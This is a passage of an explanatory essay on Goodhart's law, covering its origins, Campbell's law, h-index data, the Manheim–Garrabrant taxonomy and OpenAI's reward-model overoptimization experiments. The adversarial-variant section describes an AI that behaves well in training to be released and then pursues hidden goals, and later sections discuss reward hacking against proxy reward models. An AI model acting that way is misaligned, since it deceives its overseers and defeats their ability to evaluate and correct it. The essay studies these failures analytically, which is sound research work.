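The Wikipedia article *Goodhart's law* has a subtler mistake. By 2026 it said that Strathern was citing Hoskin for the slogan's exact words. The mistake is understandable, because Strathern goes on to write that "Hoskin describes this as 'Goodhart's law'", but Hoskin's wording was the one with "every measure" and "bad measure". The article also misquoted Strathern. She had written of instruments for monetary control that "lead to other devices for monetary flexibility having to be invented". The article changed this to "led to the invention of other devices",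 which makes a general remark read like a report of a single event.

These slips matter when people use Goodhart's name as evidence. The slogan comes from an anthropologist's paper, which supports it with an observation about degree classes. Attributing it to a central bank adviser in the 1970s makes it sound like the lesson of a failed policy.

### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point before Goodhart, in work on evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, he argued, the stronger the pressure on them to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was supposed to track.

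Campbell counted this as two laws, though most writers now treat it as one and call it Campbell's law. The first law is about the indicator and is close to the slogan, while the second is about the activity behind the indicator, which the slogan doesn't cover. Campbell's comment on schools includes both. He wrote that when test scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and also "distort the educational process in undesirable ways". The claim that exam targets make teaching worse relies on the second law.

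Campbell also hedged his laws. He offered them "at least for the U.S. scene", a phrase that people leave out when they quote him, and called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". In one of his examples, people trusted Chicago's census more than its vote counts, even though voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few and would have been easy to falsify. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and power, while politicians had made little use of the census. To limit what the numbers decide, he wanted researchers to evaluate policies but refuse to evaluate the individuals who run them, since people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the evaluation.

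Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell deserves priority. Goodhart made his remark in July 1975, but Campbell had presented his ideas at conferences in May and October 1974, and Rodamar traces earlier formulations to about 1969. The reprint of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* confirms that Campbell gave "a version" of the paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, but that version may not have included the famous sentence. Manheim also puts Campbell first and treats the two discoveries as independent.

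Campbell has a good claim to have first published the general worry about indicators and decisions. That does not make him the first to state Goodhart's claim, which was about the collapse of a relation and involved no corruption. If anything, Campbell has a better claim to the slogan than Goodhart does, since he was writing about indicators in public life. Nina Hood, an education researcher in New Zealand, in effect credits him with it by describing Campbell's law as the idea that a measure stops being effective once it becomes a target. A 2026 blog note, *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, associates Goodhart's law with the value of the measure and Campbell's with the social pressure. It quotes the researcher Cat Hicks, who thinks most people who invoke Goodhart's law mean Campbell's. That is probably right for complaints about schools, hospitals and the police, where the worry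 is usually about what the pressure does to the work.

### The h-index and scientific prizes

The slogan can be tested with data on the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005 as a single score for a scientist's output. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Universities and funders soon began using it for hiring, promotion and grants, so it became a target in a fairly clear sense.

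Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, asked how well the index matches the judgement of other scientists. They took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics, and gathered their publications from two databases, the larger of which covered 2.6 million articles and 221 million citations. They measured reputation by prizes and honours, from Nobel Prizes to membership of national academies. About three-quarters of the 4,000 researchers had none. For each year they ranked the researchers by h-index and by number of awards, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This statistic is 1 if two rankings put every pair of people in the same order, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. A τ of 0.34 means that, ignoring ties, the rankings agree on about two pairs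 in three.

For physicists, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average across all four fields and both databases fell less, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead, with average τ falling from 0.32 for predictions made in 2004 to 0.24 for those made in 2014.

In physics, the correlation held for two decades and collapsed within 15 years of the index's introduction. That timing fits the slogan well, but Koltun and Hafner tie the decline to changes in authorship. In some large collaborations, every member is an author of every paper. Among the highly cited physicists, the average number of co-authors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. Each co-author gets full credit for every citation, so thousands of them can have a very high h-index at once. This can happen even if nobody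 joined a particle physics experiment to raise their h-index.

Giant collaborations do not fully explain the decline, which remained strong when Koltun and Hafner removed researchers who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper. Koltun and Hafner see the largest teams as the extreme end of a broader shift in how scientists publish. Some of that shift could be a response to the h-index, because adding a colleague's name to a paper takes little effort and raises the colleague's score. The study was not designed to separate this from other reasons teams have grown, such as the size of the equipment, and it has no comparison group of scientists whose employers ignored the h-index. Other citation measures that give every author full credit, including plain citation counts, also declined, but these may have been targets too.

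The choice of researchers matters too. The 1,000 most cited people in a field have already been strongly selected for citations, and, as with the university that admitted only students with top marks, a correlation can be much weaker within such a group than in the whole population. A τ of zero among elite physicists therefore doesn't mean that the h-index is useless for telling a productive physicist from an unproductive one. Awards are also only a proxy for scientific merit, and prize committees are influenced by fashion.

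Koltun and Hafner also tested a repaired version, h-frac, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. A paper with 1,000 citations and 500 authors then gives each author two citations. The average τ for h-frac was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019, so it did not decline. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had long before recommended sharing credit this way to deter authors from "coining false brownie points".

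Few employers have ever used h-frac, so it has not been a target in the way the h-index was. Its stability could mean that the correction for team size works, or only that measures stay good until they become targets. The slogan would get a proper test only if universities began to hire by h-frac, which would give scientists a reason to leave junior colleagues off their papers.

### What the slogan commits its users to

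The slogan works well as a warning. Someone who knows no statistics can ask whether anyone's job depends on a number and, if so, know to check it against something else. In their book *How to Read Numbers*, Tom and David Chivers apply the law to the British government's promise of 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day in 2020. The target was first defined as tests carried out and later as the capacity to carry them out. When the government announced success, the number of useful tests was far lower than the figure it gave. Readers can see what went wrong without knowing Goodhart's 1975 sentence. The slogan also fits the case Strathern wrote it for, and Goodhart cites it without objection as a restatement of his idea.

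Under the slogan, a measure that becomes a target loses its usefulness, so anyone applying the slogan has to say what the measure is useful for. The slogan leaves the cause open. In Strathern's example, the cause could be hard work or lenient marking, and in the COVID-19 case it was the same government that had set the target. Adding gaming to the slogan, as Biagioli does, narrows it to one of several causes.

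The slogan implies that a measure stops being good as soon as it becomes a target. Strathern's next sentence describes a gradual decline ("the more ... the poorer"), as does Campbell's law. This graded wording fits the evidence better. When five more graduates in every hundred get a 2.1, a 2.1 becomes a slightly worse filter, and the average correlation between the h-index and awards fell by about 40%. The slogan is therefore too strong if people read it as a law without exceptions. American state tests have been targets for years and, as noted earlier, their results still follow those of the national test, with some exaggeration.

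The slogan implies nothing about progress toward the goal. A 2.1 can become a worse measure of what graduates know whether they know more or less than they did when 2.1s were rare. Anyone who cites the slogan to show that a target has done damage needs evidence about the goal itself, as Campbell's second law and the strong version both require.

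## The four variants defined by Garrabrant and Manheim

The slogan doesn't explain why a measure stops being good. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, gave four possible reasons in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. He called them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant works them out in more detail. In MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant calls it a write-up of "my taxonomy". That description fits most of the paper, but the meaning of "causal" changed between the post and the paper, and neither the paper nor the announcement mentions the change.

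In the paper's model, a regulator steers a system that can be in many states. "Regulator" means anyone who chooses by a proxy, such as a teacher or a ministry. For each state s, the regulator can see the proxy value M(s) but not the goal value G(s). Selecting the states where M(s) reaches a threshold c is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. The causal effect requires an intervention, and the adversarial effect requires another actor with its own goals.

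### Regressional: selecting the error along with the goal

The university that admitted pupils by exam mark experienced the regressional effect, because a very high mark usually took luck as well as knowledge. In general, the proxy equals the goal plus some error. Manheim and Garrabrant also call the effect "tails come apart", after a 2014 essay by Gregory Lewis.

Suppose the proxy is the sum of the goal and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Across all cases, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71. If a regulator selects the top 1% by proxy, their average proxy score is 3.77. Half of that is goal and half is error, so the average goal rises from 0 to about 1.88. It would rise to 2.67 if the regulator could see the goal and select on it directly. Within the selected group, the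 correlation between proxy and goal is only about 0.30. As with the exam marks, selection has raised the average goal but made the measure worse at ranking the cases that remain.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post replying to Garrabrant, argues that this is not Goodhart's law, because a proxy that was a decent but imperfect measure before is still one at the top, so nothing has collapsed. The post concedes that a correlation usually falls when the range of cases narrows, but doubts that Garrabrant meant this.

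The example supports the objection. In the whole population, the best guess of a case's goal value is half its proxy score, and these guesses are typically off by 0.71. Both facts hold exactly among the top 1%. The correlation falls only because the selected cases have such similar proxy scores, with a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 1.41, that the errors are now much larger than the differences between them. In 1975 Goodhart used "regularity" to mean an equation that predicts one quantity from another, and in that sense the regularity survives. The post suggests limiting the law to losses beyond the error that comes with any imperfect proxy, which would exclude the regressional effect.

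Garrabrant considered this the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid. If nothing else is going wrong, the regulator should still choose the option with the highest proxy score, but should expect its true value to be lower than the score. In the example, halving the score corrects for this. A regulator who doesn't know how large the errors are can use a second proxy whose error is independent of the first proxy's error. If the regulator selects on the first proxy, the second will average 1.88 in the selected group, the same as the goal. Machine-learning researchers do much the same when they set aside some data for testing.

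A closer proxy also helps, and Manheim recommends combining several imperfect measures. In this example, selecting the top 1% on the average of two proxies with independent errors raises the average goal value from 1.88 to 2.18.

Manheim drew a more cautious lesson in his blog post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018). He wrote that because the regressional effect is unavoidable, nobody should let an AI system optimize a fixed metric without constraints, and that its designers should either limit its optimization power or keep adjusting the metric. In the bell-curve example, holding back gives a worse result, because the top 10% by proxy have an average goal value of only 1.24. Garrabrant's advice is therefore better when the regressional effect is the only problem and the error doesn't have a heavy tail. Manheim's advice makes sense for a regulator who can't be sure of that, which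 is the usual situation.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the relation held

States with an extreme proxy value may be very different from the ordinary states in which people observed the relation between proxy and goal. Garrabrant's example was Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Among ordinary people, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder and he needed leg braces to walk.

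The definition is the same in the post and the paper, but the paper divides the effect into two cases. In "model insufficiency", one relation holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version that works only in the range where the data came from. The error varies systematically with the state, so selection can favor states where it is large. Suppose that a crop's yield is x − 0.05x², where x is rainfall in some unit, and that a farmer has seen only plots with x between 0 and 2. The farmer concludes that yield equals rainfall, which is off by at most 0.2 for those plots. If the farmer then buys land by rainfall, a plot with x = 10 yields 5 instead of 10, and a plot with x = 20 yields nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant note that machine learning often goes wrong in this way, when a model leaves out terms that are small in the training data but large elsewhere.

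In "change in regime", the relation between the proxy M and the goal G itself differs from one region to another. The paper's model is G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is above a. For example, an instrument may under-read wind speeds above those it was built for, so the usual link between measured wind and damage fails there. In this model, crossing the boundary need not cause lasting harm. If x is 0, y is −5 and a is 10, the goal is 9 when the proxy is 9 and 6 when the proxy is 11, but from there it rises with the proxy again. If y were larger than x, crossing the boundary would be a gain.

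Garrabrant's 2017 post has a mathematical example in which the goal declines for good, even though the relation doesn't change and no unusual error occurs. The proxy and the goal follow bell curves with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, but only points within a distance of 5 from the centre are possible. An optimiser draws many points and keeps the one with the highest proxy. With a few hundred draws, the best proxy is about 3 and the goal is about 2.4 on average. With more draws, the average goal peaks at about 2.7, when the proxy is near 3.7, and then falls because of the boundary. A point with a proxy of 4.9 can't have a goal above 1, and at a proxy of 5 the goal has to be 0. Without the boundary, the extremal effect disappears but the regressional one remains.

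Garrabrant's remedy was to choose an option with a high proxy score, but not one so high that it falls far outside the conditions where people learned how the proxy relates to the goal. One method he mentions, "quantilization", chooses at random from, say, the top 1% of ordinary options instead of taking the very best. In the example with the boundary, this gives an average goal value of about 2.1, however many points there are to choose from, which is a little below the peak and far better than the zero that unlimited search ends with.

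Manheim recommends something similar for organisations under the name "limiting maximization". A bonus for reaching a fixed number of sales gives staff less reason to alienate customers than a commission on every extra sale. But limits can cause trouble too. In a working-paper version of his article, Manheim cites a rule that caps the hours airline crews can be on duty. Once airlines had to measure the hours, they treated the cap as a target and scheduled crews as close to it as they could, so crews may now be more overworked than before the rule.

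A regulator also needs some way to notice when the proxy moves outside the range of past data. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* suggests moving slowly and checking against something external, especially once this happens. Manheim considers the problem difficult but well defined.

### Causal: acting on the causes of the proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant define the causal effect as a change in the relation between proxy and goal caused by the regulator's intervention. They illustrate it with someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be correct at first, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and make the model wrong.

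The paper gives three versions as diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the regulator changes one item.

| Version | Arrows | What the regulator sets | Effect on the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared cause | From X to the proxy and from X to the goal | X | Changes along with X |
| Intermediary | From the goal to X, then from X to the proxy | X | None |
| Metric manipulation | Any | The proxy itself | None |

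In all three, the proxy afterwards carries no information about the goal. But the effect on the goal itself is quite different.

In the shared-cause case, suppose the proxy and the goal each equal X plus an independent error, where X and both errors follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.5, and selecting the top 1% by proxy raises the average goal by 1.88. If the regulator instead sets X to 3 for everyone, the average goal rises by 3. But the proxy and the goal then vary only through their independent errors, so their correlation falls to 0 and selecting by proxy gains nothing more. The teacher in the first section who drills general test-taking skill is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the outcome need not be worse overall, but that further selection or intervention based on the metric can backfire.

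Fever is an example of an intermediary. Flu causes a fever, which raises the reading on a thermometer. Paracetamol lowers the fever and the reading, but the patient still has flu, so the reading can no longer be used to tell who has it. Holding the thermometer under a cold tap would be metric manipulation, as would a teacher changing grades directly.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate these cases from mistakes about causes that lead to bad selection. A regulator may think that the goal directly causes the proxy and miss that the proxy has another cause as well. Manheim's working paper gives the example of colleges that admit students by their school grades, which reflect both ability and a preference for easy courses. Even if no student changes behaviour, the colleges may end up admitting people who care more about grades than about learning. Because the colleges selected students without intervening,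 the paper counts this as a worse regressional effect, or as an extremal one if the extra cause behaves irregularly.

### What "causal" meant in 2017

Garrabrant's post defined the causal effect differently. In his version, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy may fail to raise the goal. His example was someone who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. Height helps people play well, but practice doesn't make them taller. As Garrabrant noted, this is the familiar warning that correlation does not imply causation.

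The two definitions agree on some cases, but not on the shared cause.

| What the regulator does | Causal effect in 2017? | Causal effect in 2018? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raises a shared cause, so proxy and goal both rise | No | Yes |
| Changes an intermediary, and the goal stays the same | Yes | Yes |
| Sets the proxy directly, and the goal stays the same | Yes | Yes |
| Selects existing cases by proxy after mistaking the causes | No | No |

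In both texts, the proxy and the goal share a cause. In the 2017 post, the regulator pushes up the proxy and leaves that cause alone, so the goal doesn't move. In the 2018 paper, the regulator pushes the shared cause itself, and the goal moves with it. The post's definition is about whether the goal responds, and the paper's is about whether the proxy still tracks the goal. A teacher who drills test-taking skill has a problem only under the 2018 definition. The older meaning is still used, for instance in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which describes a common cause that optimizing the proxy does not move.

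In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim tried to clarify the 2018 meaning of causal Goodhart. He wrote that acting on a mistaken picture of the causes leads to regressional or extremal effects, while the causal effect arises when the regulator's action changes the causal structure. He gave the example of officials who kill birds to protect crops and overlook that the birds also eat insects. But this looks like the kind of mistake he had just excluded, since the birds ate insects all along. When a reader asked for a real causal case, Manheim's answer didn't settle the question because it described a badly specified request. In it, someone asks an AI system for a cup of H₂O, and the system serves equal parts ordinary water and heavy water because there are two forms.

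The paper and the post also differ on whether the regulator has to be wrong about anything. According to the paper, the causal effect requires neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding, but the post describes it as "always a mistake of understanding". The paper is right about its own shared-cause example, since a teacher could know exactly how drilling would affect the correlation between two tests and do it anyway.

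The remedies depend on the definition. For the problem as defined in 2017, Garrabrant suggested choosing among existing options where possible instead of trying to raise the proxy. For example, picking the algorithm with the best test score doesn't change how it performs. When the regulator has to act, Garrabrant proposed using statistics to work out the causes and checking that the proxy causes the goal.

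Manheim doubted that this check would work. He argued that even randomized trials don't reliably reveal the causal structure unless researchers test all combinations of factors, and ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. He also thought that the usual precaution of having an AI system limit its impact wouldn't help, because the system would estimate that impact with the same faulty model. When a reader questioned his claim that inferring causes is computationally intractable, he replied that computational complexity was not his area of expertise.

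Garrabrant's check would also give the wrong answer for the shared-cause case from 2018. A score on one test does not cause a score on another, so a regulator who applied the check would refuse to drill pupils in test-taking, although drilling raises both scores. Once pupils have been drilled, the regulator needs a new measure, and Manheim's general advice to set dates for reviewing every metric suits this case well. For ordinary organisations, his 2023 article recommends the less technical safeguard of writing down how an action should lead to the goal before rewarding it. A school that wants to reward attendance would have to explain how attendance produces learning, and might realise that pupils who come only for the credit could sleep through the lesson.

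### Adversarial: someone else responds to the proxy

In Garrabrant's 2017 definition, the adversarial effect occurs when optimizing a proxy gives others a reason to tie their own goals to it, which destroys the proxy's link to the regulator's goal. For example, basketball hopefuls who know that teams like tall players may lie about their height. Garrabrant also applied the definition to an AI that behaves well during training in order to be released, then pursues its own aims once it has enough power. Here the proxy is good behaviour in training, which is correlated with the AI's hidden goal because it gets the AI released.

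Manheim and Garrabrant split this into two groups, according to whether the regulator has offered an incentive.

They call the case without an incentive adversarial misalignment. The other actor, the agent, selects first, knowing that the regulator will select afterwards. They name one version after Campbell's law, although Campbell wrote about people corrupting an indicator and nobody does so in this model. The regulator's proxy is M_R = G_R + X, where X is the regulator's error. The agent has seen this proxy and selects on its own metric, M_A = G_A · X, which is its goal multiplied by that error.

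Suppose a university admits pupils by exam mark, and a mark is knowledge plus exam technique (X). A political society wants the university to admit its loyal supporters (G_A). The society controls places on a preparation course that every applicant must take, and gives them to pupils for whom loyalty times technique is high. Both are measured from the average, so below-average values are negative. The society therefore picks loyal pupils with good technique, but also disloyal pupils with bad technique, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The university's cutoff then removes mostly the pupils with bad technique. Those left are mainly loyal, so the university has unknowingly completed the society's selection. The paper says that the agent's metric and the agent's goal have zero correlation until the regulator selects, but this is true only if X averages zero, a condition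 the paper leaves out.

When the regulator creates an incentive, Garrabrant and Manheim call the result a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India that they treat as possibly untrue. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them, and in the end there were more cobras than before. The incentive changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R, where M_R is the regulator's proxy, so the agent now also wants a high value of that proxy.

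In a normal cobra effect, the agent acts on some cause of the proxy that the regulator overlooked or thought was constant, such as the number of cobras in captivity. Manheim's working paper gives an example from American health insurance. An insurer may pay for counselling or medication for panic disorder but not for generalized anxiety disorder, so a clinician whose patient can't otherwise afford care may be tempted to change the diagnosis. The diagnosis then becomes a less reliable guide to the patient's illness, which hurts the insurer but may well help the patient.

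In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent changes nothing and only selects harder than the regulator would have. Suppose a company pays a recruiter according to the test scores of the company's hires, and the scores follow the model from the regressional example. If the recruiter searches ten times as widely and sends the top 0.1% of candidates instead of the top 1%, average ability rises from 1.88 to 2.38, but so does the amount by which the scores overstate it. The incentive has worked in this case, so "cobra" is a misleading name.

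Manheim and Garrabrant say that agents produce adversarial effects through the other three mechanisms, so these effects are not a fourth mechanism. In a footnote, they classify a teacher who changes grades according to who counts as the regulator. The effect is causal if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial if a school board is the regulator and the teacher is the agent. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the adversarial category for being too broad and for being defined by agents while the other categories are defined by statistics. In reply, Manheim pointed to a later paper of his in which he argues that every failure involving several agents is also a failure that one agent could produce, brought about by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

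Still, the label matters for remedies, because an opponent can adapt to them. Garrabrant suggested keeping the proxy secret, for example by not telling employees how the company evaluates them, but he doubted that this would work against an AI much more intelligent than people. Manheim's 2023 article discusses several ways of making a metric harder to game:

| Remedy | How it hinders gaming | Its cost |
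| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | People can't aim at a metric they don't know | It wears off as people see who gets rewarded |
| Choosing the metric afterwards | Evaluators can ignore or punish attempts at gaming | It is open to favouritism, and feedback comes late |
| Random weights | Gaming any one part pays less | Rewards can seem unfair or arbitrary |
| Several measures | Gaming one is not enough | No help if the same trick works on all of them |

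Adding exams in more subjects, for instance, doesn't help if pupils cheat in all of them. Manheim also suggests "pre-gaming", in which designers try to work out how they would exploit a metric before introducing it.

These remedies can conflict with those for the other effects. Garrabrant's one idea for dealing with very capable adversaries was to choose a simple proxy and optimize it as hard as possible. Suppose someone wants a plan for getting to Mars and fears that an adversary has hidden something harmful in the proposals. If speed is the only criterion, a plan with extra baggage will probably lose to the same plan without it. But the fastest plan is also likely to involve more acceleration than a human body can take, which is an extremal failure, and the remedy for extremal failures is to optimize less. Garrabrant said his idea was not a good one, only the best he had.

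### Whether any variant covers 1971–74

Manheim and Garrabrant begin with Goodhart's 1975 remark but don't claim to explain it. They write in a footnote that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed", because nobody had formally laid out Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the related terms. They promise a separate paper on how their categories relate to the original discussion.

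The failure of the Bank of England's money equations doesn't fit the regressional variant. Nobody was selecting quarters or countries for high values of M3, and the equations stopped predicting M3, whereas in the regressional example the prediction rule still holds.

The extremal effect fits Britain in 1971 less well than the phrase "change in regime" suggests. In the paper, the regime changes when the proxy passes some value, whereas in Britain it changed on the date of the reform. Hacche's forecast for M3 was already significantly too low in the first quarter after the reform, before M3 had time to reach an unusual level.

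The reform fits the causal effect as the paper's introduction describes it, which is any action by the regulator that causes the collapse. It doesn't fit the full definition, which adds that the regulator intervenes to maximize the metric, because the Bank wasn't trying to raise M3. The three diagrams don't quite fit either, because the banks' new competition for deposits gave the proxy a new cause that did not affect the goal in the same way. The closest diagram is the one for the normal cobra effect, in which the proxy has a cause that the regulator overlooked, but in that diagram an agent uses the cause to raise the proxy.

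That leaves the adversarial effect, which Garrabrant named in his 2017 post as the main mechanism behind the original law. The companies that ran the merry-go-round of loans and deposits inflated M3 for their own profit. But no one was paying them, or the banks, for a higher M3, so this was not a cobra effect. It was not adversarial misalignment either, because no one was exploiting the Bank's reliance on the figure. The record better fits Manheim's 2023 article, which describes what Goodhart noticed as a breakdown in inference when the rules change.

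## How later papers restated the four variants

The four names caught on, and writers who use them usually cite Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper. Several of these writers, starting with Garrabrant, have changed a definition.

### Regressional: "cannot be avoided" and "easiest to beat"

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided". A year later Demski and Garrabrant (2019) called it "the easiest form of Goodhart to beat" in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about AI systems that are part of the world they act on. They proposed correcting the noisy score with a Bayes estimate, which pulls it towards typical values.

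In the last section's bell-curve example, the Bayes estimate is half the proxy score. Halving every score removes the overestimate but doesn't change the ranking, so the regulator picks the same cases and does no better than before.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this, and give a case in which the correction improves the choice. Suppose the goal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. A score of 10.5 almost certainly means a goal value of 0.5, and a score of −9 almost certainly means 1. A regulator who chooses the higher of two raw scores gains 0.28 on average, because half the time the errors have opposite signs and determine which score is higher, while a regulator who uses the Bayes estimate gains 0.56.

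So each claim is right about a different problem. A regulator using any inexact proxy does worse than one who can see the goal, and no correction removes that loss. The regulator can avoid the overestimate at the top, though, if they know how the errors behave. Manheim and Garrabrant's sentence is too strong if it also covers the overestimate, because a Bayes estimate is inexact but still right on average at any cutoff.

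Demski and Garrabrant point out that even the easiest variant is hard to handle, because Bayes estimates are often impossible to compute in practice and deserve trust only if the truth is among the possibilities the estimator considers. They find the second problem worse for the extremal effect, because a search that optimizes hard against someone's estimates tends to find the proposals those estimates misjudge. Quantilization, which picks at random from the best fraction f of ordinary options, limits the damage. If ordinary options look better than they are by c on average, the chosen one looks better than it is by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.01, that limit is 0.1 for the top tenth and 1 for the top hundredth, so the guarantee weakens as f shrinks.

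### Causal: a return to the 2017 meaning

*Embedded Agency* mixes the two definitions of the causal effect. It first describes selecting for a proxy in a way that breaks the proxy's connection to the goal, which is close to the 2018 definition. It then describes someone who raises the proxy but fails to raise the goal, which is Garrabrant's 2017 definition. Its example, carrying an umbrella to make it rain, fits the 2017 definition.

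*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) cites only the later paper but also gives the earlier meaning. It describes the causal variant as involving "a non-causal relationship between the proxy and goal", so that intervening on one may fail to affect the other. This is nearly Garrabrant's 2017 wording, except that he spoke only of intervening on the proxy. Intervening on the goal can still affect the proxy, as when the goal is rain and the proxy is the number of open umbrellas.

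Thomas and Uminsky's summary leaves out the 2018 paper's shared-cause case, which includes the teacher who drills test technique. A reader who knew the variant only from their summary would look for a goal that failed to move and see nothing wrong. They describe the regressional variant as one in which the difference between proxy and goal "is important", which would fit any of the four.

One of their own examples shows why the distinction matters. Researchers looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke, and found accidental injuries and colonoscopies among them. The records covered only diagnosed strokes, and diagnosis depends partly on who goes to the doctor, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use a lot of health care. In the 2018 scheme this is a worsened regressional effect, not a causal one, even though the link between these factors and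 stroke is non-causal. A hospital that used the model to choose patients for a prevention programme would only be selecting, and under both original definitions selection cannot produce the causal effect. The remedy is a better record of strokes.

*Embedded Agency* also predicts, without offering data, that as optimization pressure rises, the regressional effect will roughly appear first, followed by the causal, the extremal and the adversarial.

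### Measuring the effect with a "gold" model

In 2022, OpenAI published data on Goodhart's law in reward models. Companies that train chatbots ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then optimize the chatbot's answers for a high score from the reward model. The reward model is the proxy, and people's actual preferences stand for the goal. Finding out when people start to like the optimized answers less would require asking them repeatedly, which is expensive.

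In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They could then optimize against a proxy as hard as they liked and measure the gold score without more human labelling.

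The researchers optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score, which is selection alone. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

One of Gao and colleagues' sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, whose proxy score was almost four times as high but whose gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the clean trends appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model is also a flawed judge, since it scored the pothole sentence higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues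 say their main limitation is that the experiment cannot detect any gap between the labels and what people really want.

### The distance measure and the two formulas

Gao and colleagues compared amounts of optimization using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post on the same methods, explains the divergence in terms of selection. If only answers from some subset are kept, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the chance that an answer from the original model falls in that subset. Keeping the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 units, called nats. For best-of-n the exact figure is log n − (n − 1)/n. The formulas use the square root of the divergence, d = √KL.

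For best-of-n, the average gold score R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is 0 for the original model, and α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the method of optimization. In both, α sets the initial rise and β bends the curve down. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it runs as follows.

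| Answers to choose from (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve. For reinforcement learning, they instead tried several formulas and kept the one that extrapolated best. They acknowledge that this formula must be wrong near the start, where its slope is infinite.

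Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Optimizing a language model of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion did not make the overshoot worse, though the experiments covered only these two sizes. Adding a penalty for distance during reinforcement learning improved the gold score no more than stopping early did.

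Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same effect, so Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a good measure of optimization pressure within one method but not across methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

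### Matching the formulas to the variants

Gao and colleagues then used the four variants to interpret the curves. For the regressional effect, they assumed that the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, each additional proxy point raises the expected gold score by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points. Because this effect alone never makes the gold score fall, they took it to be the difference between the proxy's slope and α in the early part of the curve.

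In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton attributed the downturn in true reward, and so the coefficient β, mostly to the extremal effect, because optimization moves the answers away from the kind in the proxy's training data. They treated the causal effect as a generalization of the regressional one that would look similar in their curves. They set the adversarial effect aside because they thought models in 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable of it.

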